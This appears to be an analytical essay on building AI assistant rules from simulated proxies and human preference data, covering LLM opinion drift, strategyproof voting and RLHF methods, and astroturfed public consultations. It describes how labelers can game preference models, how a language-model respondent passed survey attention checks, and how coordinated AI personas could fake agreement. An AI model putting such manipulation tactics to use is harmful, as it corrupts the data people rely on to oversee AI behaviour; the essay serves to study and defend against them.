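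Some prompts steer the model without telling it what to do, because the model recognises the experiment. Given only the instructions, six current models correctly identified what a simulation was about in 65.2% of cases. In one simulation, agents seemed to arrange their friendships as a textbook theory predicts, with two friends sharing enemies, for example. When the researchers hid the "friend" and "enemy" labels and let agents infer relationships from conversation, the share of arrangements that fitted the theory fell from 61% to 34%. The researchers chose this and four other simulations because they already thought the designs were flawed, so the results don't show how often such findings fail to hold up. But a proxy that recognises a consensus-building exercise might likewise produce a consensus because that is the exercise's purpose.

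### Drift during debate

Proxies with neutral, carefully written personas may still change their views during a debate for reasons that have nothing to do with the people they represent. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) reported this with models that are now old. The study had simulated Republicans and Democrats debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, and added an agent told only that it was an American. The partisans gradually moved towards this default agent's position, even when it took no part in the debate. This happened even when Republicans talked only to other Republicans, whereas groups of like-minded people often become more extreme. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) later described a similar drift across several models, in which Republican agents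 moved towards neutral while Democrats hardly moved.

Taubenfeld and colleagues then showed how to move the end point on purpose. They had a model answer 100 political questions as a Republican, 20 times each, and trained it on its own answers. This took less than ten minutes on one consumer graphics card. The default agent's views shifted, and so did those of the partisan agents, though their personas hadn't changed. A stronger version of the training cut the default agent's rating of how serious a problem racism is from 8.4 out of 10 to 0.4, and lowered the model's score on a common-sense test by about two points. A sponsor could do this and publish every persona, and a reader would find nothing wrong with them. Readers therefore also need to know exactly which model the sponsor ran and whether it had any extra training.

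Newer models vary widely in how firmly they hold an assigned view. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) gave agents committed positions for or against electric car subsidies and let them debate for 20 rounds. Agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed in two opposed camps. With Claude Opus 5, the camps largely merged, and only 60% of agents were still on their assigned side at the end. In all five models tested, every agent kept its side when it answered the same survey 20 times without discussion.

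This seems to conflict with Jang and colleagues, whose agents moved almost as much when they couldn't see what anyone else had written. But those agents were still writing arguments, and the agents without discussion in the electric-car study weren't, as Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues point out. Writing arguments may itself change a model's position. Another of Jang and colleagues' tests fits this explanation. When they showed agents an argument against their current view and labelled it as the agent's own earlier statement, 81 to 93% switched sides.

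Adding one sentence to the prompt can largely stop the drift. Jang and colleagues found that about half of their agents changed sides when the prompt didn't mention their starting position, and far fewer did when a sentence restated it. Either prompt is defensible, because real people remember their opinions and also change them. If most of the company's proxies start out favouring option A but the model leans towards B, the company can keep the majority for A by including the sentence or let it disappear by leaving the sentence out.

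Drift can also carry a group to a position that none of its members held at the start. If agents only averaged their opinions, the result would stay between the lowest and highest starting points. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, add a pull towards a fixed belief inside the model, which they call an anchor. In their formula, agent *i*'s confidence in an answer changes from one round to the next as follows:

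xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) − α Σⱼ [xᵢ(k) − xⱼ(k)] − βᵢ [xᵢ(k) − bᵢ]

The α term moves the agent towards the others whose answers it sees, and the β term moves it towards its anchor, bᵢ. Suppose two proxies begin with 20% and 40% support for reporting serious crimes, and the model behind both has an anchor of 90%. If the formula holds and the pulls are moderate, both proxies end near 90%. The evidence for this is mixed. Pokharel and Dantu tested three models on medical diagnosis, where there is a right answer. Including the anchor clearly improved predictions of new debates for only one model, Llama 3.1, and made them worse for another, gpt-oss-20b.

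If the company uses several models in the same debate to cancel out these leanings, the most influential model could sway the others. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates between pairs of models and found that each model has a characteristic way of ending a long conversation. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku strongly shifted its partners towards its own style, and GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. Much of this concerns how the models talk, so it is weaker evidence about which policy they would settle on.

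### When simulations match people

Despite the failures, some simulations match human data well. Cummins describes a study by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples, covering 476 effects. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real results and were at least as good as human forecasters', though they tended to overstate the size of the effects. In a study by Dillion and colleagues, a model's moral judgements correlated with people's at above 0.90. Deck and colleagues cite a simulation of 156 psychology and management experiments by Cui, Li and Zhou, which reproduced between 73% and 81% of the main effects.

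A high correlation still doesn't show what a majority would accept. Suppose 20%, 30%, 40% and 45% of real people would let an assistant report four different crimes, while 55%, 65%, 75% and 80% of the proxies would. The correlation is perfect because each proxy figure is 35 points higher than the real one. Yet most proxies accept reporting in all four cases, even though most people reject it in each.

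Rules also tend to depend on combinations of conditions. Someone might accept reports about threats to life only if a member of staff checks them first, and never accept reports about fraud. When the effect of one thing depends on another, experimenters call it an interaction. Cui, Li and Zhou's simulation reproduced only 46 to 63% of interactions. Models can also fail to respond to small changes of wording that alter the meaning. Cummins reports that Schröder and colleagues reworded moral scenarios so that they looked similar but meant something different. People changed their judgements, while the models gave nearly the same ratings. A model like that could give the same rating to an assistant that reports when a life is in danger and one that reports when a life may be in danger.

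The successful studies support some modest uses. The company could ask proxies which of two explanations of option B people would probably find more acceptable, then check the answer with a small survey. It could also use them to find arguments it has overlooked. Jang and colleagues think this is the more promising use of simulated debate, since their agents produced varied arguments for both sides even though they got the public's opinions wrong. If a proxy points out that a novelist's research can look like a murder plot, the company can judge that objection for itself, regardless of how many real people would have raised it.

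## Collecting honest answers from people who know what their answers are for

Even a perfect simulation of a person will repeat that person's exaggerations. People have little reason to exaggerate in an ordinary opinion poll, but they have more when they know their answers will train a proxy or a preference model (a model that predicts which of two responses people would like better), because the result may become a rule they have to live under.

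Suppose the hypothetical company is leaning towards option B and asks five participants how sure its assistant should be that a life is in danger before it reports a user. Their honest answers would be 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80%, and the company plans to take the average, which is 50%. The participant who wants 60% says 100% instead. The average becomes

(20 + 40 + 50 + 100 + 80) / 5 = 58

so her lie has brought the rule to within two points of what she wants.

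The same lie would achieve nothing if the company used the median, which is the middle of the five answers when sorted. The median is 50 whether she says 60 or 100. She can move it only by naming a figure below 50, and that moves it away from what she wants. The other participants can't gain by lying either, because one already has the rule he wants and the rest could only move the median further from the figures they want.

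If everyone exaggerates, the average can still be right. The two participants who want less than 50 say 0, the two who want more say 100, and the average is 50 again, although four of the five answers are false. In a less symmetrical group, the exaggerations would not fully cancel out. It is more dangerous when only some people exaggerate, because they gain influence at the expense of those who answer honestly.

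### When lying can pay

A rule is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others say. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick a single winner from people's rankings without using chance. If people may rank the options in any order, and at least three options can win, the only such rule that is strategyproof is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person's favourite always wins.

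The theorem matters for training AI because developers often combine preferences without choosing a voting rule. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), standard preference learning can amount to a Borda count when annotators differ in ways hidden from the model. A Borda count, the method used in the near-duplicates example, gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second. Suppose three annotators rank the company's options A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who favour B falsely rank C, which everyone likes least, above A, then A drops to 6 points and B wins.

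The theorem shows that someone could gain by lying in some situation, but not that such situations are common or that anyone would recognise one. It also doesn't apply when there are only two options, because a majority vote then gives nobody a reason to lie. Adding chance to the rule offers only limited help, since Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof rule with an element of chance must be a lottery over rules that either follow one person or choose between two fixed options.

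The median avoids the theorem in a different way, by relying on single-peaked preferences, the same condition that stops majority votes from forming a circle. Preferences are single-peaked when each person has one favourite point on a shared scale and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. As *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) explains, the economist Hervé Moulin proved that the strategyproof rules for such preferences are the median and its generalisations. Some of these include "phantom voters", fixed votes that the designer adds in advance.

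Phantom voters let the sponsor steer the result. If the company adds two phantom votes for 100%, the median of the seven votes rises ten points to 60%. The rule is still strategyproof, because no participant can gain by lying, but strategyproofness doesn't stop the sponsor from moving the result. The company might have a good reason to do so, such as wanting to be especially careful before reporting anyone.

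*Strategic Proxy Voting on the Line* (2023) shows that voting through representatives can also restore the incentive to lie. Suppose views are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and each person follows the nearer of two representatives, whose honest positions are 30 and 90. Sixty per cent follow the one at 30, so the median vote is 30. If the other claims a more moderate position of 50, she attracts everyone above 40 and moves the median to 50, which she prefers. A company that interviewed a few people, built proxies from them and matched every user to the closest one would give those few people the same incentive.

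### Rules with several parts

The options for most real norms don't fit on a single line. Even the company's three options don't if some people like B least, and a full reporting rule has several dimensions. Taking the median or majority view on each dimension separately is safe only if people's views on one dimension don't depend on the others.

Suppose three participants vote on whether the assistant needs high or low certainty, and on whether staff must check each report. Ana wants low certainty with a check, but if there is no check she would rather have high certainty. Ben wants high certainty and no check. Carla wants low certainty and no check. If all three vote honestly, the result is low certainty and no check. Ana can see that the check will lose, so she gets a result she prefers by misreporting her ideal rule and voting for high certainty, which then wins two to one.

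Sometimes the parts also have to add up to a fixed total. If the company has 100 staff hours a week for checking reports, warning users and hearing appeals, and three participants each want to spend all of them on a different task, the median for every task is zero. Researchers have designed more elaborate median rules for budgets, but many of these assume that people judge budgets other than their favourite in a particular way. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) notes that researchers have used several measures of distance from a person's ideal, and examines which of them real choices support. A rule that is strategyproof under one measure may not be under another.

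Written opinions are harder still, because they have no natural order. A person or model first has to turn each text into a position and a strength of feeling, and a participant can influence that step by overstating her objections. Even if the final step is a median, she may gain by misrepresenting her position.

### Lying to a preference model

Developers usually ask people to compare pairs of responses. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out what lying can achieve in that setting. In their model, *k* people, whom they call labelers, each compare *n* pairs of responses. Each response has known features, such as how well it protects privacy, and each labeler gives every feature a weight. The value of a response to labeler *i* is

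rᵢ = θᵢ · φ

where φ is the list of features and θᵢ is the list of weights. Labelers occasionally pick the response they value less, but they do so less often when the difference is large. A strategic labeler invents false weights and answers every comparison as someone with those weights would.

The training method is strategyproof if honest answers always serve a labeler at least as well as false ones, on average:

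E[Jᵢ(honest answers, others' answers)] ≥ E[Jᵢ(false answers, others' answers)]

Here Jᵢ is the value to labeler *i* of the model that results, and the inequality must hold whatever the others have answered.

Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that two recent methods fail this test, one that maximises the total value to all labelers and one that protects whoever is worst off. In their example for the first method, adapted to the company's case, one labeler cares only about users' privacy and another only about potential victims. A balanced response scores ½ on privacy and ½ on protecting victims. A second response scores ¾ on privacy and 0 on protecting victims. If both labelers answer honestly, the balanced response wins with a total of 1 against ¾, and the privacy advocate gets ½. If she pretends to dislike protecting victims as much as she likes privacy, the balanced response's total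 falls to ½, so the second response wins and she gets ¾.

In the worst case, one liar can ruin the result for everyone else. Suppose ten labelers all want the same good response, each with a strength of 1. An eleventh would gain very slightly from a bad response, which is full of legal citations that nobody cares about. She pretends to care about legal citations with a strength of 10, so the method picks the bad response and the others lose almost everything. The lie depends on the honest labelers' preferences looking weak beside hers, so limiting each person's influence would make this harder.

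Removing the incentive to lie can lose just as much value. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can in the worst case deliver as little as 1/*k* of the best achievable total value, where *k* is the number of labelers. Their proof turns the training problem into a vote and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose five labelers each have a different favourite response, but all share a second choice that they like almost as much. Choosing that response would please everybody. But a strategyproof method has to either follow a single labeler, perhaps one drawn by lot, which pleases one person out of five, or restrict itself to two fixed options, which may not include the shared second choice.

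Kleine Buening and colleagues then proposed a method that is nearly strategyproof under extra assumptions. It uses each labeler's comparisons to estimate their weights, with a range of uncertainty. It takes the median weight across labelers for each feature, and repeats this for all the weights within those ranges. It then chooses the model whose lowest score under any of these medians is highest. A labeler who likes a feature can't turn a negative median positive by claiming to like it more, just as the participant who wanted 60% couldn't move the median by saying 100%.

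Ignoring constants and logarithms, the most that a labeler can gain by lying is

κᵢ √(*d* / *n*)

where *d* is the number of features and κᵢ is larger if the labeler's comparisons leave some of the model's possible behaviour poorly covered. With the same coverage, four times as many comparisons halve the limit. If the labelers are honest, the result falls short of the best achievable average by at most about √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*), with the second term also depending on coverage. That second term shrinks only if the number of comparisons per person grows faster than the square of the number of people. With 1,000 labelers, each would have to make well over a million comparisons before this guarantee meant much, although the method may do better in practice than its guarantee.

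The method also assumes that a model can raise or lower each feature independently. The company's assistant can't do this, because catching more threats to life means exposing more private conversations. And a median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose two people slightly favour reporting on weak evidence, with weights of +1, while a man whom the police once arrested by mistake strongly opposes it, with a weight of −10. The median is +1, although the average is −2.7. The welfare guarantee assumes that the median is close to the average, which may be wrong in a lopsided population like this one.

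More recently, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) looked for other strategyproof methods in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assumed that people report their weights directly, so preferences don't have to be estimated from noisy comparisons. They showed that a method is strategyproof exactly when it works like a menu. Other people's reports determine which models are on a participant's menu, and she gets the one that her own report ranks highest, so lying can't get her a model she likes better.

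One method of this kind holds a separate vote on every case the model will face. In each test conversation, participants would vote on whether the assistant should report the user. A privacy campaigner can vote no, but she can't make her vote count for more than anyone else's. Another method picks a participant at random and follows that person's preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a single model can give everyone the same expected benefit as this lottery. Both methods face the trade-off that Kleine Buening and colleagues found. Case-by-case voting ignores how strongly people feel, and the lottery can miss a compromise that everyone likes almost as much as their first choice.

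### Do people change their answers?

All of this matters mainly because experiments suggest that, once participants know what their answers are for, many don't simply answer the question.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from people. One group was told that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. In the first experiment, which had 213 participants after exclusions, this group rejected more unfair offers ($3 or less) than a control group did.

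These participants might have rejected unfair offers to get better ones for themselves later. A second experiment, which began with 339 people, therefore added a group whose AI would make offers only to others. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and the researchers found no significant difference between it and the group training an AI for themselves. However, rejecting an offer cost participants very little, because the researchers paid out only 5% of one randomly chosen round. Turning down $3 cost a participant at most 15 cents.

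*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended this work to five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people, and again found the change whether or not participants could benefit. The change persisted even when people played again after being told that their choices would no longer train AI. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), Kool cautioned that the team had not asked about motives, and that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences at all. The team's later experiments, in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), suggest that people rely more on intuition than calculation.

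Users of recommendation systems behave more strategically. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it over two five-minute sessions. They told some participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and told the rest that the study was about the general population's taste. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave a third no information. In fact, the player chose songs at random for every group.

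People who thought likes and dislikes mattered most used those buttons 11.7 times on average, while people who thought listening time mattered most used them 6.4 times. Expecting personal recommendations led people to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes. It also led them to click about seven more times on controls that the instructions had never mentioned, which makes it less likely that they were only trying to please the researchers. People over 35 also adapted their behavior.

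Many participants who clicked "like" more often may just have been trying to express their real tastes more clearly, but some described giving false answers. One gave a thumbs-up to a song they "hated" because they loved the band and wanted to hear similar music. When Cen and colleagues asked about behaviour outside the experiment, about 47% of participants described adapting to an algorithm on purpose, 28% did not, and the rest were unclear. These shares are rough because ChatGPT classified the answers, and its count of strategic users varied a lot between runs.

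Neither experiment closely resembles a vote on a rule for AI. Someone who trains a music player gets all the benefit, whereas one participant among a thousand has little effect on a shared rule and so might see little point in lying. But some people gave up money to train an AI for strangers, which suggests that some participants would lie anyway, at least when it costs them very little.

### Lies, campaigns and second thoughts

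Saying 100% when you want 60% is exaggeration, but rejecting an unfair offer in order to train an AI can be sincere. A participant may accept $2 for herself because she could use the money, but reject it when her answer will train an AI because she believes an AI shouldn't offer people $2. She is answering a different question once she knows that her answer will affect others. For a company that wants a rule people can justify to one another, the rejection may be the better evidence. The company should try to prevent exaggeration, but it has no reason to prevent answers like hers.

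If people become stricter about fairness when they know they are training an AI, a sponsor can influence the result by deciding whether to tell them. People also differ about what is fair. A participant who feels responsible for potential victims may move towards option C, while one who feels responsible for innocent suspects may move towards option A. A sponsor that reminds participants of only one of these groups is steering their answers, even if every answer is sincere.

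Organised groups can shift the result more than individuals can. If 200 of 1,000 participants agree to say 100% when they want 60%, the average rises by eight points. The median resists this, since no group of people with single-peaked views can make all its members better off by misreporting together. But a campaign can still recruit real people who sincerely want 100%. Two such recruits would move the median in the five-person example from 50 to 60, just as the company's phantom votes did, though inventing participants is cheaper than recruiting them.

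Organised groups can also manipulate case-by-case voting, even though no individual can. Suppose one third of participants strongly want staff to check reports, another third strongly want users to be warned first, and everyone else is mildly against both. Each proposal loses by two to one. If the two groups agree to support each other, both proposals win by two to one, and each group gets what it wants most while giving up little. Legislators often trade votes this way, and it can produce a better result because it lets people express how strongly they feel. But the votes no longer show what a majority thinks of each proposal. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a training method in which the limit on a group's gain from manipulation depends on its true share of the population.

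A strategyproof rule offers little help against people who honestly want to ruin the model, because it only stops people from gaining by lying about how they want the model to behave. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to be racist, sexist and antisemitic, and Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours.

### Are most participants too busy to cheat?

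A sponsor might reply that real annotators are more likely to answer carelessly out of boredom than to misreport their views on purpose, and two papers support this. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) attributes much poor annotation to exhaustion and lack of expertise and does not assume bad intentions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that many answers express no real preference. An annotator who has no settled view on how certain an assistant should be before it calls the police has no preference to exaggerate.

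But if most participants are tired and answer carelessly, a few strategic ones can have a lot of influence. Preference models infer how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose. Someone who clicks almost at random seems to have weak preferences, while a campaigner who picks the more private response every time seems to have very strong ones. This is the situation in which one liar did so much damage in Kleine Buening and colleagues' example.

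Gaming an average also takes little knowledge. A participant only has to guess whether the result will fall above or below her own view, then answer as far as possible in the other direction. Manipulating a Borda count is harder, because she has to know which rival is the main threat to her first choice. Elaborate training methods are even harder to predict, but a participant who has the published rule can ask a chatbot how to answer. An honest sponsor therefore faces a dilemma, because outsiders need to know the rule to check the result, but publishing it helps participants game the result. A strategyproof rule avoids this dilemma, because people who understand it have no reason to lie.

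The reply is strongest when there are many participants and the result isn't close. If 5% of participants say 100% when they mean 60%, the average rises by only two points, and the company can accept a threshold of 52% instead of 50%. A two-point rise matters more when it determines whether a proposal passes.

### How misreporting shows in data

When people exaggerate to influence an average, their answers pile up at the ends of the scale. In the five-person example, when everyone exaggerated, two answers ended up at 0, two at 100 and one in the middle. But sincere people can produce the same pattern. Many privacy campaigners really think an assistant should never report anyone, and some people choose extreme answers on every survey.

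Comparing randomly chosen groups is more informative. The company could tell one group that it will use the average of their answers and another that it will use the median, and keep both promises. If extreme answers are much more common in the first group, people are probably exaggerating. A third group, whose answers are used only for research, would show whether people's views change when they know they are shaping an AI. The company should use different people in each group, since Treiman and colleagues found that the effects of training an AI can outlast the training.

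Other lies leave different traces. Under a Borda count, supporters of option B may rank A last, below an option they criticise more harshly in their written comments. In a preference model, one participant may seem to care enormously about something that hardly affects anyone else's choices, such as legal citations. Members of a campaign may give the same unusual combination of answers on the same afternoon, although members of an organisation who are answering sincerely might do so too.

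A sponsor can make the problem worse by cleaning its data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests using the consistency of a person's attitude to judge how strong a signal their answers provide. This is a sensible way to find people who are guessing, but a campaigner who has prepared false answers will also be very consistent. If the sponsor removes everyone who answers inconsistently, it will lose many honest people who find the question difficult and keep the campaigners. It should therefore report the result with and without the people it removed.

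## Keeping out fake participants

Taking the median stops real participants from gaining by exaggeration, but it gives little protection against fake ones. Suppose 1,000 people have views spread evenly from 0 to 100% on how sure the hypothetical company's assistant should be before it reports a user. If someone adds 100 fake participants who all say 100%, the average rises from 50% to 54.5% and the median from 50% to 55%. Once the fakes outnumber the real people, whoever controls them can put the median anywhere.

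Many governments let anyone comment online on a proposed rule, so they have long had to deal with fake participants. Their consultations are the best record of what happens when anyone can take part and somebody stands to lose money. Passing off organised or automated input as the independent views of many people is usually called astroturfing, after a brand of artificial grass.

### Net neutrality and Idaho Medicaid

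In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. It received about 22 million comments. Weiss reports in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* that about 17 million of them supported repeal. That December the FCC voted 3–2 to repeal the rules.

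Many of the comments came from programs that swapped synonyms into a template. A sentence with eight parts, each with three alternatives, has 3⁸ = 6,561 versions. Analysts could spot the templates afterwards, and they judged only about 800,000 comments likely to be unique and authentic. By some estimates, more than 99% of those opposed repeal. We can't infer from this what most Americans wanted, since people who write their own comments tend to care more than others do.

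A 2021 investigation by the New York Attorney General, Letitia James, found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*). According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), a coalition of internet providers and trade groups had paid $4.2 million for 8.5 million comments. Its six contractors were supposed to recruit real commenters with prizes such as gift cards, but instead they made up the comments and signed them with the names of real consumers without their consent. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, and Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* adds that the companies had broken no laws.

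A 19-year-old student also sent 7.7 million comments under false names on the other side, in favour of net neutrality. Before the investigation, Weiss had put the total on that side at only about 5 million, so even the count is uncertain.

The fake comments probably didn't cause the repeal, because the FCC had proposed it before most of them arrived. Next TV quotes a planning document in which the campaign's organisers hoped to provide "cover" for the decision. They wanted the repeal to look popular, so they needed a large number of comments more than good arguments.

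Synonym-swapping leaves patterns, so in 2019 Weiss tested whether a language model could avoid them. Weiss used the smallest version of GPT-2, which is tiny by today's standards, to generate comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Over four days, Weiss's program submitted 1,001 comments to the federal website collecting them, 55% of the 1,810 the site received. Some described invented but relevant personal experiences. According to Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019), the site eventually blocked one of the program's internet addresses, but the program continued unnoticed from the others.

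Weiss then trained 108 online workers to recognise machine-written comments and asked them to sort a mixture of real and fake ones. They were right 49.6% of the time, no better than guessing. Weiss withdrew the fake comments, so they had no effect on Idaho's plan. But the test suggests that officials could no longer spot fakes by reading them, several years before ChatGPT.

### 20,000 emails about gas heaters

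In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which covers more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. An item on the board's agenda usually attracts fewer than ten comments, but the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that public affairs consultant Matt Klink had hired the company and later took credit for the campaign.

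Agency staff became suspicious. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several messages came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Another thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and got five replies. Two people confirmed they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it.

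The agency said it could not draw a definitive conclusion from five replies, three of them denials, and it was right. The share of fakes among the 172 messages could be anywhere from under 2%, if everyone who stayed silent had really written, to nearly 99%, if none of them had. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people, in which case a response rate of only 4% would have produced 20,000 genuine messages. Still, the three denials show that someone sent messages in people's names without their knowledge.

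Whether AI wrote the emails is also uncertain. Clevinger confirmed that CiviClick offers clients AI tools for personalising messages but denied using them in this campaign. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency's review of language patterns and metadata had raised suspicion, but the agency has not concluded that AI wrote the emails.

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. The result would have been reversed if two members had changed sides, so the campaign didn't have to persuade many people. But the board was also under other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened to take it to court, and Klink says almost 40 local governments opposed the rules.

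Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, but neither had opened a formal investigation when Takemura wrote in spring 2026. In February 2026, State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159, a bill that would let public agencies ignore comments generated by AI. The original version specifies that AI systems are not "members of the public" under the laws on open meetings and public records. Agencies would still have to recognise which comments came from AI, and the bill would do little for the three people in Los Angeles if a human had written the messages in their names.

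### The UK vaping consultation

In October 2023 the UK government asked the public about plans to reduce smoking and youth vaping. The government received 118,756 responses in eight weeks and classified 90,835 of them as the work of bots, according to *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024). These responses didn't follow the path a person would take through the form. Many were duplicates, and they arrived rapidly from a small number of internet addresses.

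Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore examined the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls it the first documented case of large-scale automated interference in a formal public health consultation. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that all but two of the flagged responses answered just three questions, and that more than 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. By its figures, 81.3% of responses would have opposed restrictions if the government had counted every one, but 79.6% supported them once the flagged responses were excluded.

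The government excluded the flagged responses, and the ban went ahead. The filter caught them because whoever sent them had been careless. A program that answered every question, at a natural pace and from many addresses, might have got through, so the 27,921 remaining responses may not all have come from real people. They also weren't representative of the public. People aged 45 to 54 sent 24% of the individual responses but make up 13% of the population.

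The evidence doesn't support the claim, made in much of the press, that AI generated the flagged responses. For example, Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, wrote that AI had created more than three quarters of the responses. But every flagged response consisted only of multiple-choice answers, and a simple script can tick the same boxes 90,000 times. Maani and Gilmore couldn't tell who was responsible, but they thought the pattern suggested a coordinated campaign, and they noted the tobacco industry's record of organising mass responses.

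### A number anyone could type in

Until recently, a single submission could add up to 999,999 to the public count of comments received on Regulations.gov, the website where most US federal agencies collect comments. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) explains that anyone who attached a file could say how many people it represented, and the site added that number to the count. When Marcum and Haddad tested this in July 2026 on a proposal from the Bureau of Land Management, the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

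The government removed the question from the form on September 4 and described the count more clearly a week later, but it didn't correct the old figures. Comparing the number of comments received with the number an agency posted shows where something may be wrong.

| Proposal | Received | Posted |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Land Management (the test) | 1,037,743 | 4,477 |
| Rules for federal grants | 496,606 | 164,654 |
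| Maintenance order for one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 |
| Copyright royalty payments | 91,510 | 0 |
| Environmental rule on protected waters | 121,798 | 2,095 |

Marcum and Haddad can't prove that anyone inflated the Airbus and copyright figures, but they can't think of another explanation. The figures in the last row probably have an innocent explanation. The Environmental Protection Agency often posts a single example of a letter that thousands of people have sent, and it had posted 47 such examples for that rule. For most proposals in a random sample of 300, the number of comments received was close to the number posted.

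The inflated counts affected news coverage, though they may never have changed a decision. Reporters cited 500,000 comments on the grant rules, about three times the number posted, as a measure of public interest. A company that announces how many people took part in its consultation could mislead the press in the same way, even if every opinion it analysed was genuine.

### Survey panels and invented communities

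The company could avoid open comments by paying a survey firm to supply participants, as *Collective Constitutional AI* did. This removes the most obvious weakness, a public link. *Attack of the bots* describes an online survey of men who have sex with men that collected 13 responses in six months. After the link appeared on social media, more than 500 responses arrived in one hour. Many contradicted themselves, and 24 supposed participants gave the same answer, word for word, to a question about their feelings.

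Paid panels have a different weakness, because people can earn money by having a program answer for them. Survey firms try to catch such programs with attention checks, which are questions that anyone reading carefully will get right. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood used a language model to build a respondent that passed 99.8% of these checks. It kept to one persona, remembered its earlier answers and matched its writing to the persona's education. The experiment showed what such a program can do, but it didn't measure how many are already on survey panels.

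If programs pass these checks more reliably than people do, the checks make the problem slightly worse. Suppose a panel has 900 people and 100 programs. A tenth of the people fail a check because they are tired, and every program passes. Removing everyone who fails leaves 810 people and 100 programs, so the programs' share rises from 10% to 11%.

Someone who only wants the panel's fee doesn't care whether the assistant reports crimes, and will probably submit whatever answers a language model gives. This is a particular problem for a simulated agreement, because the company may be using the panel to check whether its proxies answer as real people do. If many of the panel's answers secretly come from language models, the proxies will match them well, and the company will conclude that its simulation is accurate.

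An organised campaign could do more damage, and it might not need many fakes. If 520 real participants favour option B and 480 favour option C, 41 fake votes for C are enough to put it ahead. The damage grows if the company builds proxies from its interviews. Suppose it interviews 200 people and matches each of a million users to the most similar interviewee. Each interview, real or fake, then stands for 5,000 users on average.

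Until recently, a campaign that invented thousands of people had to either copy the same opinions, which leaves patterns, or pay someone to write each one. With language models, it no longer has to do either. A group of AI agents can run many personas, each with its own history and writing style, and coordinate what they say. The personas can join online communities months before a consultation opens and make a view seem common there, so that real people come to share it and submit it sincerely, and nobody checking their submissions would find anything wrong.

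Such personas could also fake agreement between opponents. Collective Constitutional AI favoured statements that both opinion groups supported, and this ranking would defeat a campaign whose members all vote alike. But an operator could have half of its personas vote like one group and half like the other on every statement except one, which they would all support. That statement would then look like a rare point of agreement between the groups.

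### Counting people and weighing reasons

All of these frauds relied on somebody counting opinions. In a count, the thousandth fake opinion adds as much as the first, and a program can produce it for almost nothing. If the company weighs reasons instead, repeating an argument a thousand times adds nothing, and the company can judge an objection on its merits whether it came from a person, a proxy or a bot.

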